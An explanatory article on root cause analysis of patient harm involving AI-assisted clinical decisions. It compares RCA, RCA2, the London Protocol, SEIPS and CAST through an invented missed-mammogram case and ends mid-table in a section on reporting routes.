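# Root cause analysis of patient harm involving AI-assisted clinical decisions

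## What a root cause analysis does, and what changes when an AI advises the clinician

Root cause analysis (RCA) is a structured review of an incident in a patient's care. Reviewers work out what happened, why, and what would prevent it from happening again. The method began in the study of industrial accidents. According to PSNet's *Root Cause Analysis* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, it is now one of the most widely used retrospective methods for finding hazards in healthcare. Since 1997, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required an RCA after the most serious incidents, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body.

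Clinicians now use AI in some of the decisions that root cause analyses examine. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, cites a 2026 American Medical Association survey in which 81% of physicians said they used AI at work, about twice the share in 2023. When a patient is harmed after a clinician has consulted an AI tool, reviewers have to separate the contributions of the tool, the clinician and the working conditions.

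### Incidents, investigators and findings

A patient safety incident is an event in care that harmed a patient or could have. NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework*, the policy for responding to such events in the English health service, includes omissions, so failing to order a test can be an incident. *Patient Safety Definitions*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) in the United States, gives the example of a nurse who hands a patient the wrong drug. Even if the patient notices the mistake and refuses the drug, it is still an incident. An incident in which no harm reached the patient is a near miss, though organisations define the term slightly differently.

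The hospital where the incident happened usually investigates it, with a team drawn from several professions. In England the hospital also decides how much effort an incident deserves. NHS England abolished the "Serious Incident" category and its threshold, and a hospital that already understands the causes of a recurring problem, and is working on them, need not investigate each new instance. However, some events, such as deaths that were more likely than not due to problems in care, always require a full investigation. At national level, investigators from the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) can enter premises, seize items and compel people to speak, but they cannot force anyone to carry out their recommendations, according to HSSIB's *How we investigate*.

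An RCA team starts by building a timeline of events from records and interviews. It then looks for active errors, which occur where people interact with the system (such as a nurse giving the wrong dose), and for the latent errors behind them, which are hidden faults in how the organisation works. A condition that made the incident more likely, such as workload, screen design or a missing policy, is a contributory factor. PSNet describes a patient who underwent a heart procedure meant for someone with a similar name. The RCA found 17 distinct errors. For example, a home-made scheduling system identified patients by name instead of record number, and a junior neurosurgeon suspected the mix-up but kept quiet because the procedure had reached a delicate point. An inquiry looking for someone to blame might have stopped at the nurse who sent the patient for the procedure without a consent form.

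"Root cause" is an odd name for the analysis of a case with seventeen errors, and PSNet notes that some specialists would prefer "systems analysis". Newer methods, such as RCA2 and the London Protocol, also treat harm as having several causes.

A root cause analysis ends with a set of actions, which vary in quality. *The Evolution of Root Cause Analysis* (Behrhorst, Gale and Van, 2025) contrasts a weak action, updating a policy on how staff communicate test results, with a strong one, adding a flag to the electronic health record (EHR) so that clinicians see similar results automatically. The strong action is itself an automated alert, so the remedy is less obvious when an automated alert helped to cause the incident.

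### Why the review does not assign blame

According to IHI teaching material, the task is to find which circumstances "led a reasonable person to make reasonable decisions" that ended badly. One reason for this approach is that investigators depend on people to describe their own mistakes, and Behrhorst and colleagues report that secretive reviews have left staff afraid of discipline or dismissal. The approach also helps prevent further harm, because a hospital that dismisses the nurse and keeps the scheduling system could send another wrong patient to the heart laboratory.

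In England, the *Health and Care Act 2022* bars HSSIB's final reports from determining blame, civil or criminal liability, or whether a professional regulator should act against an individual. NHS England asks hospitals to keep their learning reviews separate from the work of coroners, police, employers and regulators. The no-blame principle has limits, since IHI considers an RCA unsuitable for cases of negligence or wilful harm.

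NHS England also rules out any finding on whether an incident was preventable, and that rule is harder to follow when AI is involved. Asking whether a radiologist would have seen a tumour without the software's suggestion comes close to asking whether the miss was preventable. An investigator can ask this to understand the software's influence, but a lawyer may well use the answer for another purpose.

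### The main kinds of AI advice

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific advice, alerts, scores or drafts. AI advice is a broader term that covers any output of an AI tool that can influence a clinical decision, including the absence of an alert. The narrative review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that older instruments, such as laboratory analysers and monitors, give the clinician data to interpret, whereas current AI supplies the interpretation, which then enters the clinician's reasoning.

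Image readers are the most studied kind of clinical AI. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, and 88 of them concerned diagnostic interpretation. An image reader analyses an X-ray or scan and returns a label, a score or a mark on a suspicious region. The clinician also reads the image and uses their own judgment, but the order matters. A tool that works as a second reader can give its result after the clinician has formed a view. If the software scans first and highlights regions, the clinician sees its marks when they first look at the image.

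Risk scores and alerts use data from the patient's record. In one study that Strong and colleagues cover, software inside the EHR triggered alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and the researchers measured how often an alert led to action. Someone has to judge whether to respond to an alert, but if none fires, nothing prompts that judgment.

Some tools of this family also recommend treatment. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, examined AI Clinician, a research system from Imperial College London. It analyses 48 features of the patient's record and recommends doses of fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for each four-hour window. A doctor decides whether to give the dose but has no control over how the system arrives at it. The electronic record also lacks some relevant information, such as certain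 fluid losses, so the system might recommend more fluid even when any doctor at the bedside could see that the patient was waterlogged.

A large language model (LLM) is trained on text to generate text, and it may give different answers to the same input. As an assistant, it answers a clinician's question or comments on a plan in ordinary sentences. The clinician uses judgment in deciding what to type and what to accept, and one reply can mix sound recommendations with a dangerous one.

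Ambient voice technology, or the AI scribe, listens to a consultation and drafts the note, letter or summary. The clinician uses judgment when reading and signing the draft, and has mainly memory to check it against. A missing sentence is probably harder to notice than a wrong one, and it may mislead a colleague who opens the record weeks later. Only 11 of the 140 studies in the review by Strong and colleagues dealt with administrative and documentation work. But HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* describes accelerating adoption, with safety implications that nobody fully understands, and an investigation is due to report in summer 2027.

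AI agents take steps themselves, such as messaging a patient or ordering a test. The National Academy of Medicine's *Patient Safety in the Era of AI* (2026) treats combining many kinds of patient information and acting on them in real time as already feasible for AI. Shared CAIRE, a research project that studied decision-support tools with clinicians and patient actors, included tools that deal with patients outside the consultation room. The clinician approves or vetoes these tools' decisions later, when the patient may already have acted on what the tool told them.

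### Advice right or wrong, followed or overridden

An investigator can begin by placing the incident in a grid, which works for any AI tool. An override is a clinician's decision not to follow AI advice. Acting on wrong advice is a commission error, and missing a problem because the tool did not flag it is an omission error. The examples below are hypothetical.

| | Clinician follows | Clinician overrides |
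|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | A tool marks a hip fracture and the junior doctor reports it. | A sepsis alert fires, the doctor puts the fever down to recent surgery, and treatment starts hours late. |
| **Advice is wrong** | A tool rates a harmless thyroid cyst as suspicious and the patient has a needless biopsy (commission error). | A tool recommends more fluid, and the doctor sees that the patient is waterlogged and withholds it. |
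| **Tool is silent, problem is present** | No drug-interaction warning appears and the pharmacist takes the blank screen as clearance (omission error). | No warning appears, but the pharmacist checks and finds the interaction. |

Harm does not map neatly onto these cells. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) points out that staff may catch a wrong output before it causes harm, while a correct one can hurt patients if it leads to more referrals than the clinic can handle. It cites a study of 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics in which reviewers judged an LLM's recommendations actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 encounters. Of those recommendations, 67 appeared in the final documentation, which does not establish that they reached the patient. In 118 encounters, an existing risk was fully mitigated. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in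 treatment failure at 14 days.

The grid also depends on hindsight. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a benign cyst while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag may lead to a harmful procedure. Overriding it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and facing the consequences if the tool proves correct. The clinician does not yet know which row of the grid applies, so an investigator who does has to set that knowledge aside when judging whether the decision was reasonable.

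Some institutions use a similar grid to assign liability, which learning reviews exclude. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward* reports that a branch of the Shenzhen Traditional Chinese Medicine Hospital does this. A clinician who overrides a correct recommendation, or skips the mandatory verification, is liable for the resulting harm. Developers are liable for proven design flaws, and if both the tool and the clinician were wrong, a joint review decides. These rules give clinicians who doubt the tool a reason to follow it anyway, and they give staff a reason to be guarded about what they saw on the screen.

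### An invented case: the missed cancer

In this invented case, a woman's mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, shows a cancer. An AI tool analyses the image and suggests "benign". The radiologist reads the suggestion, agrees with it and reports the mammogram as benign. Doctors find the cancer fourteen months later.

In the grid, this is wrong advice that the clinician followed, or appears to have followed. The radiologist may have reached "benign" independently, in which case the tool merely agreed with a human error. The display matters too. Because the tool produced an explicit suggestion, acting on it is a commission error; if the tool had simply left the image unmarked, the same missed cancer could be an omission error. An investigator would have to answer at least these questions:

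- How visible was the cancer on the original image, to a radiologist who does not know the outcome and has no AI suggestion?
- What exactly did the tool display: a word, a score, a marked region? Which version of the software produced it?
- Did the radiologist look at the image before or after seeing the suggestion?
- What else was available at the time, such as earlier mammograms or a symptom the woman had mentioned?
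- What would the radiologist have reported without the suggestion?
- How long was the reading list that day, and what had the hospital taught its radiologists about the tool's weak points?
- Did the hospital's procedures provide for another reader, and did that reader also see the suggestion?
- What did the 14 months cost the patient in treatment and prognosis?
- Which other women received a "benign" from the same version on a similar image?

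Most of these would arise in any missed diagnosis. The last matters more with software, because one version may read the images of thousands of women and repeat the same mistake.

### Why the interaction is hard to investigate

Hospitals rely on clinicians to check the tool, but its advice influences their judgment. Habli and colleagues describe a dilemma in which clinicians can either work out their own answer every time, so that the tool adds little, or accept its advice blindly, so that nobody is checking it. They argue that nobody can therefore assure the safety of the tool in isolation, since the system now includes the clinician. The tool's influence also makes investigation harder, because a radiologist who has seen "benign" cannot reliably recall what the image looked like without it, especially 14 months later. Human colleagues influence one another too, but software adds the risk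 of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, even against contrary evidence.

The tool may also have changed by the time of the investigation. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 analysis of radiology AI devices cleared for the American market, which found that 44.9% had received software-version updates. In the mammogram case, the current software might label the old image "suspicious", but that would not show which result the radiologist saw. An LLM may give a different answer the second time even if its version has not changed, so a correct answer today does not prove that the original was correct.

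The evidence may also be split between organisations. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* traces the performance of an AI-supported decision to several possible sources: the model, its input data, the screen that shows clinicians its output, the way the ward or department works, and how closely people supervise the tool. The hospital knows its own workflow and keeps the patient's record. The manufacturer usually holds the version history and test results, and has commercial and legal reasons to be cautious about releasing them. A hospital's own team has none of HSSIB's powers to compel disclosure. In HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), its interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, wrote that managing the safety of AI is not the responsibility of any one organisation. That is a sound principle for prevention,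 but after an incident it can leave each organisation with only part of the evidence.

Johnston, Adams and Kalra (2026), in *After harm involving AI*, are less daunted. They argue that investigators have never had full access to a clinician's mind and have always reconstructed decisions from the available evidence, so they need not examine every internal computation of a model. Instead, they should reconstruct the human–AI clinical system, meaning the tool, the clinicians and the setting as they worked together when care was given. The short letter does not test this approach on a real incident, and the approach depends on the evidence having survived. An investigator can still interview a radiologist 14 months later, however imperfect the memory, but if nobody saved the tool's output there may be nothing left to examine. Johnston and colleagues accept this. They do not want a separate procedure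 for harm involving AI, but they think such harm may require new duties to log, keep and share the evidence.

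## The frameworks investigators use to find causes

Johnston and colleagues suggest that investigators could reconstruct an AI-related incident with the London Protocol, one of several existing frameworks for tracing an event to its causes. These frameworks define a cause differently, so two hospitals with identical evidence could report different causes if they used different frameworks.

The mammogram case can show these differences if the evidence stays the same each time. Suppose that investigators have established the following facts, all of them invented:

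- The tool displayed "benign" as soon as the radiologist opened the case, before they had examined the images.
- The radiologist was covering for a sick colleague and had twice the usual number of images to read.
- The woman's earlier mammogram was in an old archive and took several minutes to load. The department's procedure required radiologists to compare the two, but on busy days they often skipped this step, and the radiologist did so here.
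- Six weeks before the mammogram, the hospital had installed a new version of the software. The manufacturer had warned that it was weaker on the kind of cancer the woman had. The warning went to the IT department, which did not pass it on.
- Nobody at the hospital compared the tool's results with patients' later diagnoses.

### Classic root cause analysis

Root cause analysis came into healthcare without a standard procedure. According to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, simple analyses relied on brainstorming or the "5 whys", while fuller ones worked from a timeline through active errors to latent ones. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans, sets a standard for the fuller kind in its National Center for Patient Safety's *Glossary of Patient Safety Terms*. The glossary defines a root cause as "the most fundamental reason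 an event has occurred" and contributing factors as additional reasons that may be less basic. Under this standard, the team keeps asking why until it has reviewed every aspect of the process, and its analysis should not contradict itself or leave obvious questions open.

Software comes into this analysis only when the answer to a "why" leads to it. In the mammogram case, one team might answer that the radiologist missed the cancer because they had not looked at the earlier image. The archive was too slow, because the hospital had never moved old images to its new system. Another team might answer that the radiologist had trusted a wrong suggestion from the software. The suggestion was wrong because the new version performed worse on such cancers, and the radiologist did not know this because the IT department had not passed on the warning.

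Both chains are sound, but the one that ends at the archive does not include the AI. A hurried team might stop at its first answer, conclude that the root cause is a radiologist who did not follow procedure, and see retraining as the obvious remedy.

### RCA2 and the five rules of causation

In the National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2* (2015), an American panel of specialists tried to standardise the method, which it called "root cause analysis and action", or "RCA squared". The panel disliked the older name, "root cause analysis", partly because it mentions only analysis, but kept most of it because hospitals already used it.

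A hospital using RCA2 scores each incident from 1 to 3, combining its severity with its likely frequency. The score reflects the worst plausible outcome as well as the actual one. An incident that could have led to a death, such as the missed cancer, scores 3 however rare it is, and a 3 requires a review. A team of four to six people starts the review within 72 hours and should finish within 30 to 45 days. Staff who took part in the patient's care give interviews but do not join the team, because they might steer it away from their own actions or, out of guilt, insist on excessive remedies. The National Patient Safety Foundation suggests including people from IT or engineering, who tend to think in terms of systems.

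In an RCA2 review, the team draws a flow diagram of what happened, compares it with what should have happened, and investigates every difference. Members visit the scene, examine the equipment and work through 75 "triggering questions" about things they might otherwise overlook. These include whether the level of automation was appropriate and whether the relevant staff knew about any manufacturer's alert. The second question would reveal the lost warning. RCA2 also requires the hospital to set aside the equipment at once. This is easy with an infusion pump, but with software somebody has to preserve the version in use at the time.

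The team then writes causal statements, each linking a cause to an effect and that effect to the event. The wording follows five rules of causation, which the VA adapted from a 1999 aviation report on maintenance errors. The table applies the rules to the invented case.

| Rule | Wording that breaks it | Wording that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Show how the cause led to the effect. | "The radiologist was overloaded." | Covering a colleague's list halved the time available for each case, which made it more likely that the radiologist would miss a visible cancer. |
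| Describe what happened specifically, without vague negative words. | "Communication about the update was poor." | The manufacturer's warning went only to the IT department, so radiologists did not know of the weakness, which made them more likely to accept a wrong "benign". |
| Give the cause behind every human error. | "The radiologist relied too much on the AI." | The screen showed "benign" before the radiologist had examined the images, which made it more likely that they would overlook evidence against it. |
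| Give the cause behind every breach of procedure. | "The radiologist skipped the comparison." | Earlier images took minutes to load, so radiologists often worked without them on busy days, which made it more likely that a change in the breast would go unnoticed. |
| Treat a failure to act as a cause only if someone had a duty to act. | "Nobody noticed that the tool was missing cancers." | The hospital had not assigned anyone to compare the tool's results with later diagnoses, which made it more likely that a weaker version would stay in use. |

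An RCA2 team could report all five statements. Three of them concern the AI tool, and each describes a condition that the hospital or the manufacturer could change.

The rules forbid a team from stopping at "the radiologist made a mistake", but they don't prevent it from stopping at "the AI made a mistake". The reasoning behind the rule on human error applies equally to software. The VA National Center for Patient Safety points out that finding an error does little for prevention, but finding its cause helps. A team could extend the rule by asking why the tool gave a wrong answer on this image and why the hospital was using it on images of that kind.

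The rule about duty is hard to apply when an AI tool fails to give an alert. The VA bases the duty to act on practice standards and the obligation to provide care, neither of which binds software. To decide whether a missing alert was a cause, the team would have to find out what the manufacturer said the tool would detect and what the hospital had told its staff to expect.

### The London Protocol

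*Systems Analysis of Clinical Incidents* (Vincent, Adams and colleagues, 2024) is the current edition of the London Protocol, which dates from 2004 and builds on the psychologist James Reason's work on how organisations produce accidents. It does not use the term "root cause analysis". Vincent, Adams and colleagues think the search for a root cause oversimplifies a chain of events and directs the investigator's attention to the past. They treat one patient's journey as a "window on the system", through which the hospital can see weaknesses that will affect other patients.

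The investigators collect records, interview the staff, patient and family, and observe the place where the incident happened. They use this evidence to write the story of the care, including what went well. They then identify significant problems in the care the patient received, called care management problems. Vincent and colleagues prefer this term to "error" because it is more neutral and also covers lapses that last for hours, such as a failure to monitor someone overnight.

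Next, the investigators examine the defences and barriers that should have prevented harm. Their most important step is to look for factors that contributed to the problems at eight levels: the patient, the individual member of staff, the task, the team, the working environment, information systems and technology, the organisation, and the wider institutional context. In the London Protocol, a cause is therefore one of many influences, which the investigators rank by importance.

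Software can appear as either a barrier or a contributory factor. Vincent and colleagues give computerised decision support as an example of a barrier, an automated means of catching errors. They also added technology to the original framework's seven levels of contributory factors, because devices, digital applications and AI have changed the working environment so much.

The mammogram tool counts as both a failed barrier, because it did not catch a cancer that the radiologist missed, and a contributory factor, because it may have helped the radiologist to miss it. The hospital probably counted on two separate checks, but showing the radiologist "benign" first allowed the tool's result to influence the radiologist's reading. A team that recorded the tool only as a failed barrier would overlook this influence.

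Several of the other findings would be the same as RCA2's, such as the double workload and the undelivered warning. But Vincent and colleagues also want reviewers to question the procedures. The comparison rule may have been unrealistic in a department where old images took minutes to load, in which case the hospital should change the rule or the archive. Vincent and colleagues also extend the review over a longer period, so the team would examine the 14 months after the mammogram. They include the patient as a partner, and the woman may be the only person who knows whether she noticed a change in that time and whether anyone told her not to worry because the mammogram was clear.

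### England's framework and the SEIPS model

England's Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF) lets hospitals decide how much effort most incidents deserve and does not tie them to one method of finding causes. A team can, for example, carry out a full investigation or hold a short discussion soon after the event. For the analysis, NHS England recommends tools based on the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS), a model from human factors research.

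The SEIPS model describes healthcare as a work system in which people carry out tasks with tools and technology, in a physical environment, within an organisation, and under outside pressures such as regulation. Together these elements shape the process of care, which leads to good or bad outcomes. Vincent and colleagues consider the categories very similar to their own contributory factors. SEIPS differs mainly in its emphasis on how the elements affect one another. Software falls under tools and technology, and has no effect until someone uses it for a task.

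A SEIPS analysis of the mammogram would connect facts that an RCA might list separately. The display, the long list and the slow archive combined so that agreeing with the tool took seconds and checking it took minutes. The list and archive problems predated the AI, but the tool gave busy radiologists a quick alternative to the comparison. An investigator who watched an ordinary session might find that many radiologists work this way and that it rarely leads to harm. Vincent and colleagues expect such adaptations throughout healthcare and ask investigators to understand them in context.

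PSIRF also encourages hospitals to look for themes across similar incidents. Five late diagnoses might all involve the same software version, a pattern that no single case would reveal. But if the hospital groups them under "delayed cancer diagnosis" without recording which tool and version the radiologist used, reviewers could easily miss the pattern.

### CAST and the control model

Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) differs in treating safety as a matter of control. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed it from her accident model, STAMP. Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Leveson, explain in *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report* that an accident can happen without any broken part if control over the system's behaviour is inadequate.

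A thermostat is a simple controller that switches the heating on or off in response to feedback about the temperature. In a hospital, the controllers include clinicians, managers, suppliers and regulators, and software can be one too. Each acts on a picture of the situation, which may be wrong if feedback is missing or late.

A CAST investigator defines the loss and the hazard that led to it, then draws the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they receive. For each controller, the investigator asks what it did or failed to do, what information it had, and why its action seemed right at the time. The investigator then looks across the structure for faults in communication and coordination, and for changes that weakened it. In CAST, a cause is a flaw in control, such as missing feedback or a responsibility that nobody holds.

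Thomas and colleagues list four ways in which a control action can be unsafe, and an investigator can apply them to the mammogram. A controller may fail to act, as when the hospital did not check the new version. It may act wrongly, as the tool did when it displayed "benign" for a cancer. The timing or order may be wrong, as when the result appeared before the radiologist had looked. A continuous action may stop too soon or go on too long, as when the hospital kept the weaker version running.

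The diagram would also show why the radiologist's trust was reasonable. Suppose they had used the old version for a year and found it reliable. The tool then changed with no notice on the screen, so the radiologist's understanding of it was out of date. The IT department knew about the update but could not judge its clinical importance, and the radiologists who could have judged it did not know about it. The CAST finding might be that the hospital had no way of noticing how a change to a diagnostic tool affected diagnosis. The analysis would still include workload and slow images as part of the context in which the radiologist acted.

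Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, apply the same theory to the relationship between one clinician and one diagnostic tool. They identify five hazards:

- The clinician relies too heavily on the tool.
- The clinician is too reluctant to use it.
- Its explanations are inconsistent or unclear.
- Communication between the clinician and the tool breaks down.
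- The clinician's understanding does not match the tool's output.

Hagiwara and colleagues wrote for designers, but an investigator could use the list to examine how the radiologist interacted with the tool. The list would not explain why the tool was wrong, because the analysis leaves out data quality and algorithmic failures.

The table sets the five approaches side by side.

| Framework | What counts as a cause | Where software fits | Main finding in the invented case |
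|---|---|---|---|
| Classic RCA | The most fundamental reason, at the end of a chain of "whys" | Wherever a "why" leads to it | The slow archive or the undelivered warning, depending on the chain |
| RCA2 | A condition that made the event more likely | Among the equipment | Several conditions, including the early display and the lack of anyone to monitor the tool |
| London Protocol | Contributory factors at eight levels | As a barrier and as a contributory factor | A safety check that weakened the radiologist's own check |
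| PSIRF with SEIPS | Interactions within the work system | Among tools and technology | Agreeing was much quicker than checking |
| CAST | Inadequate control or feedback | As a controller | The hospital changed the tool with no means of noticing the effect |

### The control model in use at Veterans Affairs

Thomas and colleagues applied this theory to the clinical decision support in the VA's electronic health record. They used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for working out how a loss could happen, whereas CAST is for explaining one that has happened. The software runs on rules that people write, such as an alert for two drugs that interact, so the findings do not come from machine learning. But the VA has to install, monitor and update the rules, much as a hospital has to manage an AI tool.

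The researchers interviewed experts, drew the control structure, identified unsafe control actions, and worked out scenarios that could lead to each one. In one scenario, an overloaded server silently skips a rule check and the clinician receives no alert. In another, a doctor types a drug into a free-text box, where the rules cannot detect it. At the bedside, either failure could look like the clinician missed a drug interaction.

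Thomas and colleagues traced the scenarios to seven systemic factors:

1. Feedback goes unused, arrives late or is missing. The VA has data on how often clinicians override alerts, but nobody routinely monitors them, and detailed logs disappear after 30 days. About a third of the rules come from the vendor, and some are several versions out of date.
2. Monitoring is reactive. The health IT team learns that a rule is broken mainly when a clinician chooses to report it.
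3. Resources are short. Three or four people manage thousands of rules.
4. Oversight is inadequate. The researchers found no sign that the vendor carries out effective hazard or human factors analyses, or that the government requires them.
5. Priorities compete. Clinical specialties want different things from the rules, and the VA shares its system with the Department of Defense.
6. Nobody owns the rules. When a clinical guideline changes, no one has the job of finding the rules that depend on it.
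7. The VA learns too little from past events. The experts said that the health IT team had received no feedback from root cause analyses, even when a rule had directly caused an incident.

The last factor is a serious problem for any investigation that finds a software fault. An RCA team could correctly identify the faulty rule, but the people able to repair it might never hear about it. The 30-day limit on logs could also prevent the team from identifying the rule at all, since many incidents come to light after the logs are gone.

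The analysis rests on interviews within one organisation, and Thomas and colleagues do not regard their lists of unsafe actions and scenarios as complete. They report near misses in which a change to order names or codes disrupted a rule, but they do not measure how often patients come to harm. The study is good evidence that such weaknesses exist in a large health system, but how much each one matters is less certain.

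### How well root cause analysis works

The National Patient Safety Foundation developed RCA2 partly because the same incidents were recurring in hospitals that had already analysed them. One proposed explanation is "root cause seduction", which *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* describes as the temptation to look for a single cause. The review also reports that analyses often stop at human error.

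The remedies are often weak too. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* summarises a study by Kellogg and colleagues, which found that RCAs most often led to training and policy reminders. They rarely led to process redesign, which would be more likely to last. In the mammogram case, the typical response would be a memo telling radiologists to compare earlier images and not to depend on the AI, but the next radiologist would still see "benign" first and wait minutes for the old images. RCA2's action hierarchy is meant to raise the standard by ranking remedies according to how little they depend on human memory.

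Critics also argue that RCA reduces complicated events to a linear chain of causes. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a review of mental health investigations, covers studies that raise this objection and others that find RCA unsuited to rare, complex events such as suicide. The second objection may carry less weight for AI, because software can repeat its mistakes, which gives investigators a better chance of finding a recurring cause.

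Knowing the outcome may also distort findings. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) observe that healthcare investigations focus too much on individual culpability. They ask whether this is partly due to outcome bias, the habit of giving the result too much weight when judging earlier decisions. A reviewer who knows where the cancer was may find it hard to believe that a careful radiologist could have missed it.

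It is largely unknown whether two teams would find the same causes in the same incident. *Systems analysis of clinical incidents* (Vincent, Irving and colleagues, 2025) covers the 20 studies of incident analysis in healthcare from 1990 to 2024 that met its criteria, 12 of which used RCA. Fifteen of the 20 reported what an analysis had found, with little or no criticism of the method. Only five studied the process of analysis, and none ran an experiment or compared methods directly. The review lists agreement between investigators as a subject for future research. Until researchers study this agreement, a hospital should be cautious about treating one team's account of an AI-related incident as definitive.

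One reply from defenders of RCA is that hospitals use the method badly. Vincent and colleagues describe organisations that must produce many mandatory reports quickly and end up with formulaic recommendations. Any framework would suffer under those conditions. The National Patient Safety Foundation makes a similar case and lists warning signs of a failing review, such as a finding that blames an individual or a list of actions with no strong remedy.

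Another argument for RCA is its simplicity. In the studies that Vincent and colleagues reviewed, participants found it accessible, whereas STAMP and the London Protocol required more expertise in human factors. A small hospital without a human factors specialist may do better with a competent RCA than with a poor CAST analysis. The criticism that RCA assumes a single cause is also unfair to its better versions, since the VA's glossary states that there is rarely only one.

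The criticisms of everyday practice are well founded, but the case for replacing RCA is weaker. Vincent and colleagues found some support for frameworks with a stronger theoretical basis, particularly one from the US Navy, but it came from limited data and users' experience. They found no study showing that patients are safer in hospitals that use the London Protocol or STAMP.

### Whether AI needs its own steps

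In *Literature review and environmental scan on approaches to the review and investigation*, a report for Australia's national safety commission, Makeham, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) conclude that RCA and similar existing techniques suit incidents involving health IT. They advise investigators to combine methods where the incident warrants it and to work in a team with clinical, informatics and safety expertise. Organisations they interviewed had replicated the sequence of events in the actual system and involved vendors in their investigations. The review did not examine real incidents in Australian systems, and it predates today's AI assistants, whose varying answers make replication less dependable.

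Johnston and colleagues consider more recent developments and draw on Macrae's work. Macrae treats the AI and the clinicians together as a distributed cognitive system and wants investigators to combine clinical, technical, organisational and regulatory evidence. Investigators using the London Protocol already examine how human, technical and organisational factors interact, so Johnston and colleagues think it can be adapted to this task. The technology level added in the 2024 edition supports their view because it shows that a general framework can accommodate AI.

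However, a heading does not give investigators questions to ask. Vincent, Adams and colleagues give poor interface design as their example for the technology level. RCA2 has more detailed questions, such as whether this type of equipment had worked correctly in the past, but they suit equipment that either works or breaks. An AI tool that finds nine cancers in ten will miss one in ten even when it works exactly as its makers intended. A team could truthfully answer that the tool had worked correctly and move on without asking whether the hospital had allowed for the cancers it misses.

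Hagiwara and colleagues make the stronger claim that existing risk-management standards for medical devices do not adequately cover the interaction between clinicians and AI. Their argument concerns designing tools rather than investigating harm, but they filled the gap by adding AI-specific hazards to STPA, a general safety method. Thomas and colleagues similarly advise the VA to examine in every RCA whether a decision-support rule contributed to the event or could prevent another. They do not propose a separate review for software incidents.

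The two positions are therefore closer than they first appear. Johnston and colleagues accept that AI may require new duties to keep evidence, while those who want AI-specific steps can add them to established methods. This combination seems the most sensible course. The existing frameworks can accommodate the causes in the mammogram case, but a team without experience of AI could miss several of them. Besides establishing which version ran and what the clinician saw, it should ask:

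- What had changed since the previous version?
- How often does the tool miss cases like this one when it is working as designed?
- Why was the hospital using it for patients like this?
- Who would have noticed if its performance had declined?

Some proposals build such questions into a regular meeting, such as an AI Morbidity and Mortality review. A hospital could also test whether the questions help by giving the same closed case to several teams, half of them with the additional questions, and comparing the causes they report. This would provide some of the missing evidence on how far investigators agree.

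## How AI-related incidents are detected and reported

Mistakes by AI tools are easy to miss. A faulty infusion pump may sound an alarm, but a mammogram tool that labels a cancer "benign" looks the same as when it is right. An investigation can start only after someone discovers that the patient was harmed, suspects that software contributed, and reports it to an organisation that can look into it.

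In the invented case, the first of these steps takes 14 months. The doctors who find the cancer may review the earlier mammogram, but they will probably read the radiologist's signed report, which may not mention the AI tool. They would then record a delayed diagnosis and have no reason to name the software. The radiologist could connect the delay to the tool, but has reported thousands of other images since.

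### How often staff notice errors

ECRI, an American patient-safety non-profit, asked 124 hospital leaders in quality, safety, risk and compliance about AI errors in the past year. According to *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026), 31% had seen an AI output that they believed was incorrect or misleading, and 9%, or about 11 people, confirmed that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The two groups may overlap.

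A further 35% were unsure. Pennic's article is inconsistent about whether they were unsure that errors had occurred at all or only whether any had reached a patient, but hospitals employ these people to know about both.

The survey does not give a rate of harm, because it counts people rather than AI outputs. It also relies on respondents recognising errors, so it may well miss those that looked plausible.

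### Where a report can go

Staff in an English hospital usually enter an incident in the hospital's own reporting software, which passes it to NHS England's national service, Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE). LFPSE accepts incidents of every kind, including near misses. A nurse who catches a wrong AI suggestion in time can therefore report it, but will do so only if they think of it as an incident.

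The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK, runs the Yellow Card scheme, where clinicians and patients can report suspected side effects and problems with devices. Many clinicians do not know that the scheme already covers AI-enabled devices, according to *AI in healthcare*, the law firm Browne Jacobson's summary of evidence given to a national commission on AI regulation. A doctor might therefore report a wrong result from one to the hospital but not to the MHRA.

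American hospitals also collect reports from their staff and can share them with a patient safety organisation (PSO), which gathers reports from many hospitals and looks for patterns. Federal law keeps what hospitals send to a PSO confidential and largely out of the courts, which should encourage frank reporting. However, the manufacturer of a faulty tool, or another hospital using the same version, may never learn of the report.

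The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and publishes reports about them in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). A manufacturer has 30 days to report after learning that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that could contribute to one. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions, and clinicians and patients can report voluntarily.

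These rules suit equipment that breaks, but a mammogram tool that misses a cancer has arguably not malfunctioned if it is still performing within its published error rate. The manufacturer also depends on the hospital to report the missed cancer, and the hospital may not have connected it to the tool.

| Route | Who reports | What it covers | Weakness for AI incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
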